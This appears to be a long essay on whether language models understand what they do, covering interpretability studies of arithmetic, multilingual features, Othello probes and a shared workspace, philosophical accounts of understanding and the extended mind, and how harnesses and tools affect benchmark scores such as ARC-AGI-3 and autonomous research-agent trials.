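The model can also use a sum as a step in a longer task. When it was given (4 + 5) * 3, features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards answering 9. Other features detected that it still had to multiply, and the model used the 9 to reach 27.

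A switchboard could also send all these jobs to one adding device, but something would first have to recognise that a journal reference calls for a sum. A calculator leaves that step to its user. Lindsey and colleagues have explained how the model adds, but not yet how it recognises when to add across such varied material.

Other arithmetic uses some of the same parts as addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix plays a strong causal role in subtraction and also matters for multiplication and whole-number division. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-ten addition to reason about cyclic concepts. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) copied a network that could add six-digit numbers into a larger one, then trained the larger network mostly on subtraction. It became accurate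 at both addition and subtraction, and used the copied addition circuits for both. This shows that training will reuse a good circuit when one is available. It doesn't show that training would have built one, since the researchers inserted the circuits themselves.

### Opposites in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test with words, asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only ten were influential enough to appear in all three diagrams.

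They then replaced the features for "opposite" in each language with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model produced a synonym of "small" in that language. When they replaced "small" with "hot", again using features from English, it gave the French and Chinese words for the opposite of hot. Changing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. If the model handled the three languages separately, features taken from English wouldn't have these effects in French and Chinese.

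The swap from opposites to synonyms took effect only at about four times the natural strength of the synonym features, so those features capture the model's concept of a synonym imperfectly. The shared features also have more direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

To measure how common such sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on translations of the same paragraph. They divided the number active in both languages by the number active in either. If 50 features were active on the English version, 60 on the French and 30 on both, the overlap would be 30/80, or about 38%. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

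### A board inside the network

Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that a network trained on lists of Othello moves represented the board, although it was never shown one. The researchers had removed from its training all games that began with a certain opening, a quarter of all possible games, and the network still made legal moves in those games.

They looked for the board with probes, which are small separate programs that learn to predict something from a network's activations, here whether a square is empty, black or white. Simple probes, which can only detect a direction in the activations, did badly, but more complicated ones got 1.7% of squares wrong. Nanda and colleagues then found that simple probes worked almost perfectly when trained to predict "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The network represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to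 the opponent.

A probe may find information the network doesn't use, or may itself create part of the pattern it detects. Li and colleagues saw a faint outline of the board's layout even when they trained probes on randomly transformed lists of moves. Both teams therefore changed the network's representation of the board. When they flipped or erased a disc in that representation, the network predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board.

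This seems to conflict with the finding by Vafa and colleagues that Othello networks often got the board wrong when they had to reconstruct it. The results may differ partly because they count errors differently. If 1.7% of squares were wrong and the errors were independent, only about a third of 64-square boards would be entirely right (0.983⁶⁴ ≈ 0.33). The networks Vafa and colleagues tested also had to use the board for a new task, not just to choose moves.

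Near the end of a game, the network seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules are enough when few empty squares remain. Like the model doing sums, it uses a good representation where that helps and a simpler rule elsewhere.

### A shared workspace

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most ambitious evidence about sharing. In a well-known neuroscience theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and a small "workspace" whose contents they can all use. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar workspace in the Claude models.

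For every word in a model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the direction in the activations that, averaged over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at any moment, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The active directions often correspond to words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude was completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

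To check whether the direction for "spider" simply contains some of the direction for "8", the researchers swapped the intermediate word and the answer at different depths in the network. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier, which suggests that the model identified the animal before the number of legs. Across 50 such questions, this swap gave the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

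To test whether different tasks use the same representation, researchers swapped the model's representation of "France" for that of "China" in the same way in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent. Each time, the model gave the answer for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

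The swaps succeeded 40% to 53% of the time, and chance successes would be rare because the model had to put one specific answer first. The failures, which are harder to interpret, were most common where the original concept was only weakly present in the workspace. The swaps worked well for countries but badly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the workspace, or the directions for number words don't match its working representation of numbers. Larger numbers did appear when Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) * 2 + 7. The directions for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order from layer to layer.

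Much of what a model does bypasses the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Evidently the model uses one form of the information to write Spanish and a separate one to answer questions about it.

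Suppressing the most active workspace directions also affected some tasks far more than others. Accuracy on questions that need an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero, and translation and summarising got much worse. But the model did about as well as before on MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions, on judging whether a text was positive or negative, and on finding answers in a passage. Anthropic says in a summary that most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the workspace.

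Most of the tests a model passes may not need the shared workspace, so breadth alone doesn't show that its abilities are connected. A shorter list of tasks with hidden intermediate steps would be better evidence.

Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, which outsiders can't inspect in the same way. Independent checks have begun on open models. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, aims to reproduce a small example.

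### Fractured and duplicated parts

Researchers look for shared parts, and their tools are best at finding tidy ones. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues warn against assuming that a network that performs well is also well organised internally. They compared small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. Others learned to copy the same pictures through standard training.

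The two networks drew practically identical pictures but were organised differently inside. In the Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth. In the conventionally trained network, changing a weight tended to distort several unrelated parts of the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this second network's organisation fractured, because it stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because unrelated things affect each other. They suspect that large models have the same problem, which would make it harder for them to learn new things or be creative. But networks that draw one picture are very different from language models, and training a network only to copy a single skull does little to make it learn how mouths move.

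Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms working in parallel, with plenty of duplication. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses at least two paths. In one, the words "plays" and "sport" make every sport a more likely answer, and in the other, the name makes basketball more likely and other sports less likely.

Researchers have found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are plausible can override it. As a result, a model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than a valid one about apples being fruit.

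Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) separated a model's general weights, which matter for nearly all texts, from its specialised weights, which matter for only a few. They did this by measuring how much a small change to the weights harms performance across many texts. Removing the specialised weights badly damaged the model's ability to recite passages and answer factual questions from memory, but largely spared logical reasoning.

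Descartes thought a machine would need a special arrangement of parts for every kind of action. Language models have very many special arrangements, as he expected, but they also have some general ones, which he thought no machine could have.

### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from an idea common among philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected. They distinguish three levels, each tied to a kind of structure inside a network:

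- Conceptual understanding links the many appearances of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures. When researchers at Anthropic fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.
- State-of-the-world understanding links concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and can keep track of changes. The Othello board is their main example.
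- Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a rule that produces them. Their main example is the network that learned addition modulo 113.

The scheme makes a vague question more precise, and it allows for a model that understands one subject and merely remembers another. But it needs more work to handle the calculator. An adder is a compact circuit that produces every correct sum from one rule, so it seems to have principled understanding, the highest level. Yet neither the adder nor Nanda's small network has a concept of a number that would connect the digit 3 with the word "three" or with three crates. If the levels form a hierarchy, neither should be able to reach the highest level without the lowest, which requires such concepts.

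Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the top level, principled understanding, counts as understanding only when the lower levels support it. This explains what the calculator lacks and directs researchers to connections they can test for. It seems better than the other possible reply, that principled understanding requires a system to *discover* the rule, as the network did and the calculator didn't. A copy of the finished network would have discovered nothing, yet its circuit would be identical to the original's, so examining the two couldn't show which one understood.

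Both replies come from a theory of understanding, not from the circuits. Beckmann and Queloz accept this, and say that findings about a model's internals bear on the debate only once there is a theoretical account of what to look for. Their example is a climate model, whose calculations contain jet streams in the sense that an expert could find them there, though nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. They answer that the Othello network, by contrast, represents the board in a simple form that the network itself uses to choose moves.

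That is a reasonable standard, but a critic needn't accept it. Searle would regard even the most widely connected feature as just another symbol. If understanding requires consciousness or a living body, features and circuits can't show whether a model understands.

Internal evidence is much more useful for judging functional understanding, which is the reliable use of a concept in old and new cases. Swapping a feature found in a plain sum changed the date a model gave for a journal article, and English features changed answers in Chinese. Like transfer after training, these results are evidence against the view that a model is a collection of separate tools. They are more specific than transfer because researchers can identify which part the tasks share.

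But functional understanding also requires reliability, and finding a good circuit doesn't show how often the model uses it. The model has a circuit for logical form but still misjudges the argument about apples. To know whether a model understands such arguments, researchers would have to measure how often that circuit determines the answer, and they would also need a theory of how often is enough.

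## Systems in use: one model, or a model with tools around it

A circuit is part of a single network, but the product that answers a user's question may combine several networks with a lot of ordinary software. When the product does many tasks well, the credit could belong to one model, several models, or the engineers who connected them.

### How the parts fit together

The simplest thing to add to a model is a tool such as a calculator. Developers train the model to write a request in a fixed format, for example the word "calculator" followed by 4817 × 392. Software outside the model detects the request, does the multiplication and puts the result, 1,888,264, into the context. The model then continues its answer. Running code works the same way, except that the model writes a short program instead of a calculation.

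A router chooses which model will answer a request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used one to send simple requests to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. This arrangement resembles the switchboard with its ten thousand narrow devices, except that each model behind the router is already broad. A user can't tell from good answers alone whether a single model could have given them all.

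A mixture-of-experts network also uses only some of its parts at a time, but the choice happens inside the network. In certain layers, a small component picks a few sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, has eight experts in each of these layers and uses two per token, so only about 13 billion of its 47 billion weights are active at once. Mistral's researchers found no obvious division of the experts by subject, such as law or chemistry. The choice seemed to depend more on syntax, such as indentation in computer code. The experts are also trained together with the component that picks them, and every token passes through the same attention layers, so it is reasonable to count the whole network as one model.

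A harness can combine several of these arrangements. Burnell and colleagues expect isolating the core model to become less and less practical, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be separable. They add that the brain has specialised modules too. But testing the whole system can change what a test measures. A question about a historical event is meant to test memory, but it tests only search if the system can look the event up online. They therefore want the people in the comparison group to have the same tools as the machine.

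### Is a model less intelligent if it uses a calculator?

Unlike a calculator, a model can work out that a word problem about crates of bottles calls for multiplication, and then leave only the multiplication to the tool. Using the tool doesn't make the model less intelligent, but a correct product no longer shows that the model can multiply.

An accountant who means to enter 4,817 × 392 but types 39 will see 187,863 on the display and know that something is wrong, since 5,000 × 400 is two million. Someone who never learned what multiplication does will copy the number down. If both type carefully, they get the same answers, and the difference in their understanding appears only when something goes wrong. A tester could therefore make a model's calculator occasionally return a false answer. A model that rejected a product ten times too small would show some understanding of multiplication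 that the calculator hadn't supplied.

### Where the system ends

Some philosophers would object to separating the accountant from her calculator. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can include things outside the head, because if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should call it thinking wherever it happens. In their example, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook he always carries. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto, too, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up.

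"The Extended Mind" doesn't count every tool as part of the mind. In its example, a man named Otto always has his notebook with him, consults it as a matter of course, trusts it, and wrote the entries himself because he accepted them at the time. A calculator that someone borrows once a year would fail most of these conditions.

Krakauer cites Clark's work and goes further. He regards a model with a calculator, a code interpreter and a web browser as a different cognitive system from the same model on its own. He says that testing the model without tools is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down.

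The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa hold that only the core counts, and that Clark and Chalmers confuse what thinking depends on with what it consists of. A mathematician may need a pencil to finish a proof, but the pencil isn't doing mathematics. They also require thoughts to have meaning of their own, whereas notebook entries have meaning only by human convention. This requirement is close to the argument from borrowed meaning, and anyone who accepts it may doubt that even the core model thinks.

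In judging AI systems, how much of the solution people built into the tool matters more than where the mind ends. Chollet calls this built-in part priors. A calculator contains the whole method for multiplying but no method for deciding when to multiply. Otto's notebook contains only what Otto wrote in it. Exam boards apply a similar rule when they allow calculators in physics but ban them in mental arithmetic.

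### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of games that come without instructions. The same model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The standard harness gives models from all companies the same minimal interface, and a model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own memory features. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the record gets too long, it replaces the record with a summary, a step called compaction. Neither feature contains any information about the games.

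The 62.7% therefore measures how well Astra plays when it has to choose which of its reasoning to write down and loses the rest. The score alone doesn't show why Astra lost points. If all levels count equally, Astra might have finished every level with about 26% more actions than the reference player, since (1/1.26)² ≈ 0.63, or it might have matched that player on most levels and failed the others. The second is more likely, because ARC Prize has observed that leading models play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules.

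With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none", far more than it scored with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. With the standard harness, it oddly scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). Perhaps a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its notes, which are kept. But ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so part of the difference may be chance.

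TNW's title, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is a stronger conclusion than these results support. OpenAI had already tried the same two memory features on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July.

| Model | Without the memory features | With the memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (semi-private games) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

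The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the games differ and OpenAI ran Sol's test itself. Still, memory roughly tripled Sol's score but left it far below Astra's 99.9%, so the harness alone can't explain Astra's result.

Each figure supports a different claim about the model. The right comparison for showing that Astra is better than Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, because both scores come from the same harness and the same set of games. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, instead compared 99.9% with 7.8%, which mixes the effect of a better model with that of a better harness. The 99.9% is good evidence that Astra can work out unfamiliar games, because the adapter only lets the model keep what it has worked out for itself, and the human players kept their memories too. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, but this is a demanding requirement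 that a person who forgot every thought between moves might not meet.

The memory also fits Clark and Chalmers's conditions well. It is always available during a game, the model uses it automatically, and its contents come from the model's earlier work.

### When the harness does more

ARC Prize keeps task-specific harnesses off its official leaderboard because, according to The Decoder, it wants to measure the machine's intelligence rather than that of the people who built a system for the task. The Duke software illustrates the problem, since it worked on one game but failed on an unfamiliar one.

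Other harnesses are harder to classify. NVIDIA ran Claude Opus 5 in AVO, an agent system with a lasting memory and a supervisor that watches for repeated failures and suggests other strategies. The system completed all 183 levels of the public games with a score of 100%, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives 30.2% for the model in its official test. NVIDIA warns that the gap doesn't measure AVO's contribution, since the reasoning settings and the conditions also differed. Developers can also study the public games in advance. NVIDIA had used AVO to speed up programs for graphics chips before it tried the games, so AVO probably has little of their solutions built in. But the supervisor did some of the work of noticing when the model was stuck, which is part of solving a problem.

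Astra has also played games using a harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat, a model of the guards' patrols and a check of its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players couldn't run code and had no scratch pad. That is fair as a comparison with people. But Astra wrote the route finder itself, so any solution the program contains is Astra's own work, just as a calculator's methods are the work of its engineers.

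### Research without an answer key

Each game was designed as a test and has a winning position. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a more open task, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data.

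For each question, an agent (a model in a harness that lets it work for long periods by itself) had six days to write a paper. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 for use of the model, computing power for experiments and full access to the internet. The agents couldn't look up the answers, because nobody had published them. The original authors then graded the papers.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in their computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

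The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped most of them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it sought could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, objected that a few failures can't establish such a general claim.

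A copy of the model acting as a reviewer had made nearly the same objection and never recommended either paper for acceptance, yet the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The model could recognise weak evidence when asked to review a paper but still relied on it in its own, which looks like the gap between explaining a concept and using it, here over days of work.

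It isn't clear how well people would have done, because no human researchers attempted the same questions in six days. The original authors had spent months on their papers. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left more than half their model budget unspent, and that the original authors objected to the agents' poor choices rather than to a shortage of experiments. The reply is reasonable, but a human comparison would have been better evidence.

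The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they disclose this. On the other hand, the agents failed even though people fixed a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a rewrite when the drafts were unreadable.

To check whether the harness had caused the faults, the team repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. The new paper had many of the same faults. This agent also managed its money badly, but in the opposite way, spending nearly all of it in just over two days. Two research questions are a very small sample, and newer models such as Astra might do better.

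### Where the agents succeed

The same team had earlier used a similar harness with Claude Opus 4.6, and that agent built and released an iPhone app by itself. NVIDIA reports that AVO worked for seven days on a program for graphics chips, tried more than 500 ideas and produced a version up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own standard software. In both cases, the agent could quickly find out whether a change had helped, because an app runs or crashes and a timer shows whether a program has become faster. There is no similar test for whether a particular approach to a research question is worth pursuing.

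Quick feedback isn't always enough for a model to improve, though. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by researchers at Epoch AI in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't improve over 30 attempts at a complex board game, despite keeping notes.

Companies' success stories need particular caution, because a company can try an agent on many jobs and publish only the ones that went well. Published figures can also change. TNW reports that *Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found that five results had changed after publication. A competitor's score on a mathematics test went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Some of the changes favoured competitors, and OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points.

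Independent tests at Astra's launch gave more mixed results than its score on the games. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as the model it replaced. Astra was better at long pieces of knowledge work, but worse at customer support for a bank, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts.
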